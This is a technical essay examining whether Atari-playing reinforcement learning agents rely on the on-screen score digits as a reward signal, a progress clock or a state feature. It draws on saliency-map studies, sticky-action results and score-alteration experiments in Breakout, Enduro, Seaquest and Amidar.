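Breakout's display lag would have done much less to keep a model from relying on the digits here than it did with Michaud and colleagues' model. The clips were 25 steps long, and the formula uses only the sum over each clip, so a one-step delay matters only for points scored at the edge of a clip. A model that counted changes in the digits would still get most comparisons right.

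In a related method called T-REX, the reward model could use the total score itself as a shortcut. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ranked 12 complete games from worst to best and trained a reward model on pairs of excerpts, using the same formula. The excerpt from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game, so it usually came from a stage with more points on the display. A model could often pick the better game's excerpt by outputting the score, or even the number of digits in it.

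Brown and colleagues gave this as their reason for masking the score and the number of lives whenever the reward model was in use. They also masked other counters, such as the oxygen meter and the number of divers in Seaquest, and the part of Enduro's dashboard that shows the car's position in the race. They then trained PPO agents on the resulting rewards.

Even with the score hidden, the Breakout model rewarded more than the breaking of bricks. Of the frames that Brown and colleagues searched, it gave the highest reward to one with many bricks gone and the ball heading for another, and the lowest to one with an untouched wall. They had expected their choice of excerpts to favour rewards that rise as a game progresses. A standard DQN never receives a reward for the total score, but a Q-network would if it were trained on the output of a model that saw the score and had learned to reward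 the total. A high score would then bring more reward at every step, so it would be correct for the network to assign it a high value.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained a dueling Q-network on nine games using expert demonstrations and rewards predicted by a reward model. They too blacked out the score so that the reward model could not infer the reward from it.

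At one point, they also accidentally misaligned the blanked score area slightly between the demonstrations and the agent's own frames. The agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The covered area contained no readable score, so the agent was not reacting to a lower number. It may have learned to play well only on screens that looked exactly like the demonstrations. A Q-network can therefore fail after a change to the score area for reasons unrelated to the score's meaning.

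These three papers explain why the researchers hid the score, but they don't compare the same reward model with the score visible and hidden. The direct evidence that a reward model will use the display comes from Michaud and colleagues, mainly from one game, Seaquest.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a robot moves a joystick while a camera films the game. The screen does show the reward, but in square markers similar to QR codes next to the game picture, not through the game's digits. One marker encodes a reward of 0, 1 or −1, and another changes with every nonzero reward, so that two rewards in quick succession don't look like one. Separate software decodes the markers and passes the reward to the learning program as a number, so the value network still doesn't have to work out its own reward from the picture.

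### What would show that a DQN values a high score

Ordinary play can't show whether the digits work as a reward signal, because the displayed score and the reward rise together. An agent would shoot a shark whether it had learned to maximize points or the number on the screen, so a test has to vary the display and the reward independently.

To test whether a trained DQN values the score itself, one could take a state from its game, replace the digits with other legible scores, and record the Q-values. All four images in the stack would need the same new score, since changing only the newest one would make it look as if the agent had just scored. If the network valued the score itself, the Q-values should rise with it in every game and at every stage. Breakout would be especially useful because a higher score there normally means fewer bricks are left. A network using the score to judge how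 much of the wall remained should lower its Q-values as the score rose.

Q-values might rise equally for all actions, so higher values would not be enough to show that the agent pursues the number. To test this, researchers could add one object to the game that raises the displayed score when the agent touches it but brings no reward, and another that does nothing. They would then continue training and compare how often the agent went to each. If the digits worked as a reward signal, the agent should keep returning to the first object. According to the update calculation, any such preference would fade as the agent learned that no reward followed.

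No one appears to have published a test of either kind on a DQN, so the argument against the digits working as a reward signal is based mainly on how the DQN's updates work. The closest experiments altered the displayed score in the game Amidar, but they used actor-critic agents.

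## Do the digits work as a progress clock?

A DQN could use the displayed score to estimate how far an episode has gone, if the same score comes up at about the same moment in every episode. That is most likely when the game has little randomness and the agent keeps to one route. The most direct experiment used Sonic the Hedgehog, where an agent learned to play from the scoreboard alone, but the agent wasn't a Q-network and the scoreboard included a timer.

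### How a score comes to mark a moment

Atari games are more repeatable for a program than for a person. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that many games took their random numbers from a sequence with a fixed starting point in the cartridge. The game moved along the sequence on every frame, even on the title screen, so the time a person took to start playing made the game unpredictable. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same numbers. If it also repeats its actions, the whole game repeats, including the score.

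Suppose an agent in such a game always scores its 45th point at step 900 and always dies at step 1,000. A display of 45 then means that 100 steps remain. The game would end at the same step if the display were blank, but the digits would help a DQN predict its remaining reward because its input contains no frame counter.

An agent with a recurrent memory could keep time without the digits. Greydanus and colleagues suspected something similar of their A3C agent in Pong, which had such a memory. As the ball approached, the saliency fell almost entirely on the agent's own paddle rather than on the ball. They inferred from the saliency maps that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions.

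The score's usefulness as a clock also depends on how the agent plays. If the agent learns to survive the danger at step 1,000, a display of 45 no longer means that the game is about to end, and training has to revise the value attached to those digits. A DQN's replay memory slows this revision because it still holds steps from games in which the agent died at that point.

### What the remaining time is worth

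Take the simple game in which the agent scores an average of 0.05 points per step, but let it end after 1,000 steps. With k steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is

V(k) = 0.05 · (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᵏ⁻¹) = 5(1 − 0.99ᵏ)

If the agent always follows the same route and gains a point about every 20 steps, the display shows roughly how many steps are left:

| Displayed score | Steps left | Correct value |
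|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.00 |
| 25 | 500 | 4.97 |
| 35 | 300 | 4.75 |
| 45 | 100 | 3.17 |
| 49 | 20 | 0.91 |

In the first half of the episode, the value changes by less than 1 percent, so a clock would be almost useless. In the last 100 steps, it falls from 3.17 to zero, and a network whose input doesn't show the time will make large errors. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) gives a lower limit for such errors. If a network's input looks the same at two moments, its estimate for at least one of them must be wrong by at least half the difference between their values. This minimum error is 1.13 for 100 and 20 steps left, which is more than the correct value at 20 steps, but only about 0.02 for 1,000 and 500 steps left.

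A clock would also help before a change in the rate of reward. Suppose that instead of ending, the game enters a richer stage after k steps, where the agent scores 0.5 points per step indefinitely. The value beforehand is

V(k) = 5 + 45 · 0.99ᵏ

This is 5.3 with 500 steps to go, 21.5 with 100 and 41.8 with 20. The estimate should now rise with the score, whereas in the first game it should fall as the end nears. A network that uses the digits as a clock can therefore raise or lower its estimate as the score increases, depending on what usually comes next.

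The discount factor determines how far ahead a progress clock is useful. At 0.9999, the value in the first game would be about 48 with 1,000 steps left and 24 with 500, so knowing the time left would be useful throughout the episode. Standard DQNs use 0.99, and at that setting the clock mostly helps with events in the next few hundred decisions.

### Value estimates that follow the time

Other agents do learn values of this shape when their input reveals the time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained PPO agents on simulated control tasks with fixed time limits. In a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, the version that received the remaining time as an extra number learned that its expected return shrank towards the end, while the version without it learned a constant, roughly the average over the episode.

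Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time would work as well as remaining time if the time limit never varied. The displayed score is at best a measure of elapsed time, so it can indicate the remaining time only if episodes end at similar scores. Most Atari episodes end when the player loses a life or the game, which can happen at very different scores.

A network can also learn to use part of the image as a clock when no clock is provided. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) studied PPO agents on Procgen. In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent's only reward is 10 for reaching the goal. Two levels could begin with the same arrangement of objects but different backgrounds, and take 24 and 50 steps to complete. The best first move was the same in both, but the shorter level had a higher value because its reward came sooner.

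An agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter of two levels a higher value from the first frame. Its value estimate rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken in a level. Raileanu and Fergus concluded that it had memorised how many steps remained, using details such as the background. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this linear rise. Memorising the length of every level is harder when there are so many.

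They also trained a network to predict the advantage of each action, and its estimates did not clearly depend on the time. This fits the saliency maps of Enduro, where the score affected the value stream but not the advantage stream.

A clock can still affect which action the agent chooses when the best action depends on the time. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but then loses 1 on every remaining step. It should wait until the last step and then jump, but it can't learn this without knowing the time. A memorised route is a more extreme case because the time determines every move. One of the hypotheses in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* is that an Amidar agent looks up its actions by the score.

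### Sonic from the scoreboard

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang et al., 2019) tested how much an agent could learn from a scoreboard. It used the benchmark from *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau et al., 2018), which has 47 training levels and 11 test levels from three Sonic games for the Sega Genesis. The agents learned a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and were not Q-networks.

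The reward measured horizontal progress through the level, not the game score. On the benchmark's scale, covering the whole distance is worth 9,000, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. The on-screen score therefore didn't show the reward, and a change in its digits could only be an indirect sign of progress.

Song and colleagues trained a policy until it earned a reward of 5,000, then made saliency maps with the blur method. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, the timer, and clouds and textures in the background. The researchers reasoned that determinism had made the scoreboard a marker of progress through the level. The background could also mark progress, because it scrolls backwards as Sonic moves forwards.

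They then trained an agent on the scoreboard alone, with no view of Sonic, the ground or the enemies, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000. This is much stronger evidence than the saliency maps, since the agent must have chosen its actions either from the scoreboard or without using the picture at all.

The second possibility is a serious one in Sonic, where an agent can get far by running right and jumping. Nichol and colleagues tested an algorithm called JERK that ignores the picture and replays the sequences of actions that earned the most. After practising on each test level, it scored an average of 1,904, compared with 1,489 for PPO agents that practised on the same levels with the full picture. Song and colleagues didn't report how an agent would do with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the 5,000 came from reading the scoreboard.

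The timer keeps running when Sonic stands still, so it is a better clock than the score. An agent could use it to learn to press a button at a certain time. The experiment doesn't show whether the score digits would have been enough without the timer.

In a third experiment, Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training but left the rest of the picture visible. They compared two network designs: NatureCNN, which has the convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN, and a deeper design called IMPALA after the training system that introduced it. Average rewards on the unseen levels were:

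| Network design | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 10.6% |

The increases were two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. They support the idea that the agents had relied on a cue that was useful in the training levels but misleading elsewhere. In a new level, an agent faces different obstacles at the same time or score, so the move it learned to make at that point may be wrong. But the gains were modest, and the background could still act as a clock when the scoreboard was covered.

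Raileanu and Fergus tried to remove such cues more generally. They trained their policy network so that a second network, given the policy network's internal features for two frames, could not predict which frame came first. On unseen Procgen levels, this raised the average score only from 162.3 to 163.7 percent of PPO's, well within the variation between runs. But the comparison agent already used separate networks for policy and value, which may have removed most of the problem.

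### Sticky actions and random starts

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed *sticky actions* to stop agents from exploiting determinism. On every frame, the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The average delay is only a third of a frame, but the chance that 20 changes of action in a row all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. An agent therefore almost never repeats a long route exactly.

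The paper tested the method on the Brute, an algorithm that remembers the sequences of actions it has tried and follows the best one. It compared the Brute with DQN, training both with and without sticky actions for 50 million frames. The average scores were:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
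| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's changed by 11 percent at most. DQN evidently didn't need exact repeatability to play these five games well, so it is unlikely to have chosen its moves mainly by looking them up from the score. The result is weaker evidence about the value estimates, which could have followed the digits in the repeatable version and other cues in the sticky one without much effect on play.

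DQN's exploration also adds randomness. During training, the original agent chose a random action on 10 percent of its decisions, according to the settings listed in *Dopamine*, a software framework for these agents (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018). Hausknecht and Stone found that a rate of 0.5 percent was enough to ruin the scores of an agent that had memorised its actions. So even without sticky actions, a DQN rarely follows the same long route twice in training.

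The score can still work as a rough clock despite some of this randomness, because it follows the agent's progress rather than the number of frames. If a delay makes the agent reach an enemy ten frames late, the points usually arrive late too, and the display still matches the stage of the game. The score becomes a poor clock when points arrive irregularly. Suppose each step of the 1,000-step game independently has a 5 percent chance of bringing a point. With 100 steps left, the display would read between about 38 and 52 in two-thirds of episodes, and with 20 steps left, between about 42 and 56. These ranges mostly overlap, although the correct values are 3.17 and 0.91. With sticky actions, most games should fall somewhere between this extreme and a fixed route.

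Random starts are a weaker remedy. The usual method makes the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of an episode. This can change the enemies' positions and lead to a different game, but everything after the start is still deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that the method has no effect in Freeway and that algorithms like the Brute still perform well with it. A network could learn what each score means on several routes, particularly if the routes soon become similar. The waiting also disturbs a score clock less than a timer, since the score normally stays at zero until the agent starts playing.

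### Clocks in current Atari training

Sticky actions have been the default in ALE since version 0.5.0. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the developers chose a rate of 25 percent because it was the highest at which human testers noticed no lag. But many researchers use ALE through other software with different settings. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two current versions of each game, one with sticky actions and one without, and calls the one without them the most popular. EnvPool, a library for running many games at once, leaves them off by default.

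Recent Q-learning experiments also use a mixture of setups. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) trained DQN and dueling networks on 57 games with sticky actions at 25 percent. The Atari experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) started each episode with up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing.

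The Q-network saliency maps by Wang and colleagues and by Zahavy and colleagues date from 2015 and 2016, before *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed sticky actions as a standard for training and evaluation in 2017. If their agents trained without sticky actions, as the original DQN did according to Castro and colleagues, those agents had a better chance of learning a score clock than a DQN trained with sticky actions today. In a game such as Breakout, though, the rules tie the score to the number of bricks left, and the random delays from sticky actions don't change that.

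## Do the digits tell the network something about the state of the game?

In some Atari games, the rules make a number on the screen useful for predicting future rewards, and nothing else in the picture shows that number. Enduro's panel shows how many more cars can earn a reward that day. Breakout's score shows whether the player is clearing the first or second of two identical walls, though this matters mainly when few bricks are left. In both situations, even the best possible prediction of future rewards would be less accurate without the digits.

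### Forecasts with and without the score

Let x be the network's input with the score covered, S the covered digits and R the return. The score is a state feature if

E[R | x, S] ≠ E[R | x]

for at least some of the screens the agent reaches. The right-hand side is the best possible forecast from the rest of the picture, and the left-hand side is the best forecast for someone who also knows the score. The average squared difference between them is the most that the score can take off the mean squared error.

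A score can be closely related to future reward and still fail this test. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021), the value estimates of trained A3C agents fell as the pellets in Ms. Pac-Man and the enemies in Space Invaders ran out. The score rises over the same period, but the remaining pellets and enemies are already visible on screen, so the digits add little information within a level.

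If an agent always followed the same route, its score would pass the test too, because it would track elapsed time. That relation depends on how the agent plays and weakens when its play becomes irregular. In the cases below, the score is connected to the state of the game by the rules, so the connection holds whatever route the agent took.

### Enduro's countdown

In the best-known saliency result for the score, Wang and colleagues found that the value stream was sensitive to it in Enduro. According to the game's manual, Activision's *National Enduro Rules and Regulations* (1983), the instrument panel has an odometer, a day number and a counter of the cars still to pass. The counter starts at 200 on the first day and at 300 on every later day. When the player has passed enough cars, green flags appear, and the race continues until the day ends. A player who has not passed enough cars by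 daybreak is eliminated.

Activision counts mileage and days as the player's score, so a human benefits from driving on after the flags appear, but the agent does not. Farama gives the agent's reward as one point per car overtaken, and *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) notes that cars beyond the day's target earn nothing. The counter therefore shows the most reward the agent can still collect before the next day.

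Suppose the agent passes one car every 10 decisions. With n cars to go and daybreak far off, the value at a discount factor of 0.99 is about

V(n) = 9.55 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰ⁿ)

This gives 9.55 with 200 cars to go, 9.49 with 50, 6.97 with 13 and 3.77 with 5. The counter hardly matters for most of the day, but it matters a great deal over the last few dozen cars, even though the road may look the same.

Close to daybreak, the relation reverses. An agent that has met its quota is about to start earning again, while one that is far behind is about to lose the game. If the agent drives at the same pace the next morning, the values are:

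| Decisions until daybreak | Value with the quota met | Value with 50 cars to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 9.49 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 6.06 |
| 20 | 7.81 | 1.74 |

The agent has time to pass all 50 cars with 1,000 decisions left, but not with 100 or 20, in which case its rewards stop at daybreak.

The colours of the sky and landscape show the time of day, but not how many cars the agent has passed. Without the panel, the network would have to infer which column applied. That inference might be fairly accurate for an agent that always drives at the same pace, since it would meet the quota at about the same time each day. A crash or a slow stretch in the fog would make the inference less accurate.

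### The last 13 cars

The sensitivity of Yang and colleagues' agent shifts much as this calculation would suggest. The agent is a version of Rainbow, a Q-network with a value stream and an advantage stream. Its convolutional layers turn the four frames into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. An added module gives each cell two weights, one from each of two maps, and multiplies the cell's contents by them before passing the result to both streams. To find what each map emphasized, Yang and colleagues took the gradient of its largest score with respect to the pixels.

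For most of the day, both maps picked out the road, one following the other cars and one following the player's own car. When 13 cars were left, the map that had followed the other cars moved to the panel, while the agent drove much as before. Yang and colleagues compared this to a runner celebrating before the finish. The falling value is a simpler explanation. In the example above, the forecast with 13 cars to go is 27 percent below its level at the start of the day, while the correct steering hasn't changed. The match with the number 13 is loose, though, because at one car every 20 decisions the forecast would have fallen by only 7 percent.

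Once the agent had met the quota, both maps highlighted the flags, and the agent stopped driving. Shortly before the new day, one map shifted to the sky and mountains, and the agent sped up. This corresponds to the left-hand column of values in the table, where the forecast depends on how soon the next day begins.

The stop also suggests a connection between the panel and the agent's actions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. When no reward is available for a long time, all the Q-values are close to zero, so small differences between them determine the action. The agent may have stopped because nothing it did mattered. Also, the cue at that point was the flags, not the digits.

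These are selected frames from one agent, without a count of how often each pattern occurred. Both streams receive the same weighted picture, so the maps can't show which one used the counter. But the agent had many chances to learn what the counter meant. It averaged 2,246 points per game, and meeting the quota seven days in a row takes 2,000. The original DQN averaged 729 in the same comparison, enough for two days.

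In Enduro, estimating the value well requires the counter, particularly towards the end of the quota, but the counter rarely affects which way to steer. This explains Wang and colleagues' map. The result doesn't carry over to games whose score is a running total, because few of those totals show how much reward is left.

### Breakout's two walls

In the Atari 2600 version of Breakout, a full wall has six rows and is worth 432 points, so two walls are worth 864. Zahavy and colleagues put the highest possible score at 896, from two walls worth 448 points each, but those figures belong to the 1976 arcade machine, which had eight rows of bricks worth 1, 3, 5 or 7 points. Itaya and colleagues tested four versions of A3C for 100 games each, and the best game of every version ended at 864, which they call the highest score obtainable. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and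 global feedback* (2026) gives the same limit.

Breakout has only two walls of bricks, so when the screen is empty, the score shows whether another wall is coming. At 432 points, a second wall of 108 bricks is about to appear, while at 864 the screen will stay empty, though the two screens are otherwise identical.

The score is a state feature in Breakout, but the only information it adds to the picture of the bricks is whether the player is on the first or second wall. The missing bricks already determine how many points the player has earned from the current wall. Subtracting those points from the displayed score leaves 0 on the first wall and 432 on the second.

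At a discount factor of 0.99, even that is worth knowing only near the end of a wall. Suppose the agent breaks a brick every 20 decisions and never misses the ball. The value in clipped rewards would be:

| Bricks left in the wall | First wall | Second wall |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| 20 | 4.54 | 4.46 |
| 5 | 4.54 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 4.54 | 0.83 |

If an agent met the last two situations equally often and couldn't see the score, its best forecast would be about 2.7 for both, an error of about 1.9 each time. In practice the last bricks take longer to hit, which lowers the values on both walls and delays the benefit of the new wall.

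If an agent never clears the first wall, the score adds no information beyond what the bricks give. The network could still rely on the digits, since nothing in training favors one of two equally good cues. The strong gradients that Zahavy and colleagues found on Breakout's score are compatible with both cases, whether or not the score adds information.

### Did the score hold DQN back at 450?

The best Breakout agents of the time scored around 450, far below the maximum. Zahavy and colleagues suggested that the networks overfit the score pixels and so failed to apply what they had learned on the first wall to the second, which differs only in the score.

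One way this could happen is through the hundreds digit. On the first wall, a score above 400 always appears with few bricks, since at most 32 points remain. The second wall then starts with a 4 in the hundreds place and a full set of bricks, a combination that does not appear until the network clears a wall. If the network had learned to lower its forecast as the score approached 432, it would undervalue the new wall. An equal error across all actions would leave their ranking unchanged, so the network would play worse only if the digits also affected its choice between moving left and moving right.

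The corrected figure of 432 points per wall changes the evidence slightly. An agent that scores 450 is 18 points into the second wall, whereas at 448 points per wall it would seem to have stopped as soon as that wall appeared. If 450 is an average, it could also combine games that ended well before the first wall was cleared with others that went much further.

Zahavy and colleagues found another obstacle in their own DQN. It repeatedly returned to screens with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any of them. An agent caught in such a loop stops gaining points before the second wall appears, whether or not it has overfit the score. An agent that rarely clears the first wall also gets little practice on the second.

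Later agents scored much higher with the score visible. Nikulin and colleagues trained PPO agents on the whole screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Their baseline used the same convolutional layers as the 2015 DQN. Across five trained agents, each tested on 8,192 games, the baseline averaged 618 points and the version with an attention module averaged 624. Itaya and colleagues' A3C agents, which received the game screen at 80 by 80 pixels, averaged between 596 and 662. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* lists scores of 790 for Agent57, a descendant of DQN, and 864 for MuZero, which plans using a learned model of the game.

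So an agent can play the second wall with the digits visible, even when it uses DQN's own convolutional layers. This counts against the overfitting argument as a general explanation, but the DQNs of 2016 may still have overfit. PPO and A3C learn differently from DQN, and their agents may have reached the second wall often enough for training to correct any early mistake.

The transition between the walls may still have been difficult for them. Nikulin and colleagues' baseline averaged 618 points, with a spread of 209. If 43 percent of games had ended at 864 and the rest at 432, the average would be 618 and the standard deviation 214. Many other distributions would give similar numbers, so this is only a hint that games tended to stop around the end of a wall, and it doesn't show whether the cause was the score, the last few bricks or something else.

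### Points that end the game or add a life

Pong has a simpler connection between the score and future reward. The first player to reach 21 wins, so an agent with 20 points can win only one more before the game ends. The ball and paddles can look exactly the same at 20–5 as at 5–5, but for an agent that wins a point every 40 decisions, the value is about 2.0 early in the game and 0.7 at 20 points. The best way to return the ball is the same in both cases, so here too the digits would help the network predict the value but not choose an action.

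In Seaquest, the player gains a life for every 10,000 points, according to *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A score of 9,900 therefore means the next life is 100 points away. After the game awards that life, the display of spare lives shows it directly.

This information is of little use to a standard DQN. Its training episodes end with each lost life, so its return excludes rewards earned with a spare life. An agent trained without that rule could benefit, but only if it reached the threshold. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the original DQN averaged 5,861 points in Seaquest, while their own agent averaged 245,307. A game with that higher score would pass a multiple of 10,000 about 24 times.

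Clipping removes another possible use of the score, which is to help the network predict how large rewards will be. In Seaquest, both enemies and divers become worth more as the game goes on, and the points for each rescued diver rise from 50 to a maximum of 1,000. After clipping, the score can only help the network predict how many rewards will come and when.

Zahavy and colleagues saw this effect of clipping in their DQN for Pac-Man. A bonus box that occasionally appeared in the maze was worth 100 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary pellet, but the network gave a lower value to screens that showed the box. If clipping can make a visible bonus unimportant to the network, a score that only predicts larger bonuses should be no more useful.

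Seaquest's other indicators show that networks learn from numbers and bars at the edge of the screen. The value estimates of Zahavy and colleagues' DQN closely followed the remaining oxygen. Itaya and colleagues painted a full oxygen gauge into the input of an A3C agent whose submarine was rising for air. In their published example, the submarine kept rising for two more frames and then dived, so the gauge affected the agent's actions as well as its predictions.

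But a network may also ignore an informative indicator. In Seaquest, the number of divers on board affects future reward, because the player loses a life by surfacing without one and earns a bonus for rescuing six. Zahavy and colleagues' DQN distinguished screens with a diver on board from those without, but having a diver didn't raise its value estimate, and the agent never collected more than two. Digits that pass the state-feature test could improve a forecast of future reward, but finding out whether a particular network uses them that way requires changing the digits and recording what happens to its value estimates.

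## What happens when the displayed score is altered?

When researchers changed the on-screen score while a trained agent played Amidar, the agent earned less reward, often because it died early. So either the digits or the disturbance from changing them affected its play. But the agent used A2C, not Q-learning, and the same change could affect a Q-network quite differently.

### Few tests behind the maps

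The experiment comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, in which Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen also surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps. Of 90 papers that cited one of four common kinds of map, 11 used maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 such claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had additional experimental evidence. None of the 21 claims that relied on gradient maps had been tested.

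Two of the three tests changed the image on the screen. Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet beside a route that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned, and the agent followed the route without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they inverted the formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third test, they collected more evidence from repeated games.

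Three of the 46 claims are about the displayed score. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that DQNs may overfit to it in Breakout, and Mott and colleagues make the other two claims. A fourth claim, by Yang and colleagues, is about Enduro's countdown. None of the four was based on an experiment.

Atrey and colleagues recommended stating such claims in a form that an experiment could refute, naming the salient object, what the network has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow. They then tested three claims of their own. In Breakout, they shifted the wall of bricks sideways to see whether the gap in it stayed salient, as it should if the agent had learned to aim at gaps. The saliency depended heavily on where the gap was. In Amidar, moving enemies closer to the player or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency. The third claim was about Amidar's score.

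### Four false scores in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages and earns points for each segment the first time it is covered. Covered segments change colour, and touching one of the five enemies is fatal. On the saliency maps, the score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or might be using the score to look up its next action. They designed the experiment to test a hypothesis that combined these explanations, which was that the agent had learned to use the score to guide its movement around the board and so followed similar paths from game to game.

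They changed the score using Toybox, a reimplementation of Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders (*ToyBox*, 2018). Researchers can pause a Toybox game, edit its internal state and let it continue. If they edit the score, the game draws the new number in its usual digits, so the network receives a legible score rather than a blurred or blacked-out one. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) compared the games with the originals by training ten agents with each of three algorithms, A2C, PPO and ACKTR. The agents' scores and rankings were similar in both versions, but the comparison did not include a DQN.

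The Amidar agent had the convolutional design of the 2015 DQN and trained for 40 million steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Atrey and colleagues then altered the display in four ways:

| Change | What the agent's screen showed |
|---|---|
| Repeated reset | The score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random score | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed score | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
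| Countdown | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 points less at every step |

Atrey and colleagues ran 50 samples and recorded the first 1,000 steps of each, measuring the accumulated reward and the average saliency in a box around the score. All four changes altered the reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. They concluded that the saliency maps could not explain the agent's behaviour, since similar maps accompanied different results.

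The experiment is more informative about saliency maps than about the score's role. It shows that a false score can harm an agent's play, which no saliency map could show. But Atrey and colleagues plotted the rewards as curves and did not list totals, so the size of the harm is hard to compare between conditions. They also called their choice of agent arbitrary, because they were mainly interested in the method.

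### Problems with the correlations

Atrey and colleagues also calculated whether the changes in reward and in saliency went together. For each altered game, they took the difference from the original game in both quantities and correlated the two differences. The coefficients were:

| Change | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random score | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
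| Fixed score | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Countdown | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes the object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one change to the score. In its table, however, the correlations are significant for the reset, the random score and the countdown (p < 0.001 for each) and insignificant only for the fixed score (p = 0.20). The sentence in the text may have been meant to read "significant for all but one".

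The p-values are doubtful. They match the standard formula's results for about 1,000 independent observations, so the calculation apparently treated every time step as independent. But accumulated reward hardly changes from one step to the next. If only every twentieth step added new information, the largest object-masking correlation, 0.274, would have a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 10⁻¹⁸. Even if that correlation is real, it would account for less than 8 percent of the variation.

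Another problem is that after an agent died, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. Suppose an agent with a false score plays normally, with the usual saliency on the score, until it dies at step 400. The original agent survives, keeps earning reward at a steady rate and has constant saliency on the score. The differences between the two agents in saliency and reward are both zero for the first 400 steps. After that, the saliency difference is negative and the reward difference keeps falling. Over 1,000 steps, the two differences have a correlation of 0.74, although the false score didn't change the saliency while the agent was alive.

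Because saliency counts as zero after an agent dies, it is puzzling that the average stayed so close to normal. If half the agents had died by step 500 while the original agent survived, their zeros would have halved the average from then on. Most deaths must have come late, or the original agent must have died at similar times. Without the survival times, we cannot tell how much of the lost reward came from early deaths and how much from worse play before them.

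### A lost clock or an unfamiliar picture?

The possible roles of the digits lead to different predictions for the altered games. An agent that does not use the digits might still play badly because the changed picture disturbs its network.

| Role of the digits | Fixed score | Countdown from 3,000 | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Value shifts, play changes little | Value starts high and falls, play changes little | Value jumps, play changes little |
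| Progress clock | Harm grows as the true score moves away | Harm from the start | Harm whenever the number is far from the true score |
| State feature | Harm only where the true score affects the best action | Same, with a larger error | Same, with a varying error |
| None, but changes disturb the network | Little harm | Harm throughout | Harm mostly just after each change |

The row for the reward signal lists little change in play as the expected result because the false scores did not depend on the agent's actions, so the agent could not raise the number by choosing one passage over another. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether the agent wanted a higher score, and the main argument against that idea is still based on how training corrects the value estimates.

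The state-feature account is also unlikely to explain much of the harm. On the first board, the coloured segments already show most of what the score shows, and the best route depends on the enemies and the passages not yet covered.

It is more plausible that an agent uses the score as a progress clock in Amidar. The game is deterministic, and its enemies move in fixed loops that depend on the time, not on the player. Tosch and colleagues gave the enemies other movement patterns and removed the player's ability to jump over them. The A2C agent then died quickly under every pattern except the one it had trained on. They inferred that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid them. An agent that relies on memorised paths could benefit from a clock, though the coloured segments and the enemies' positions also show how far the game has progressed.

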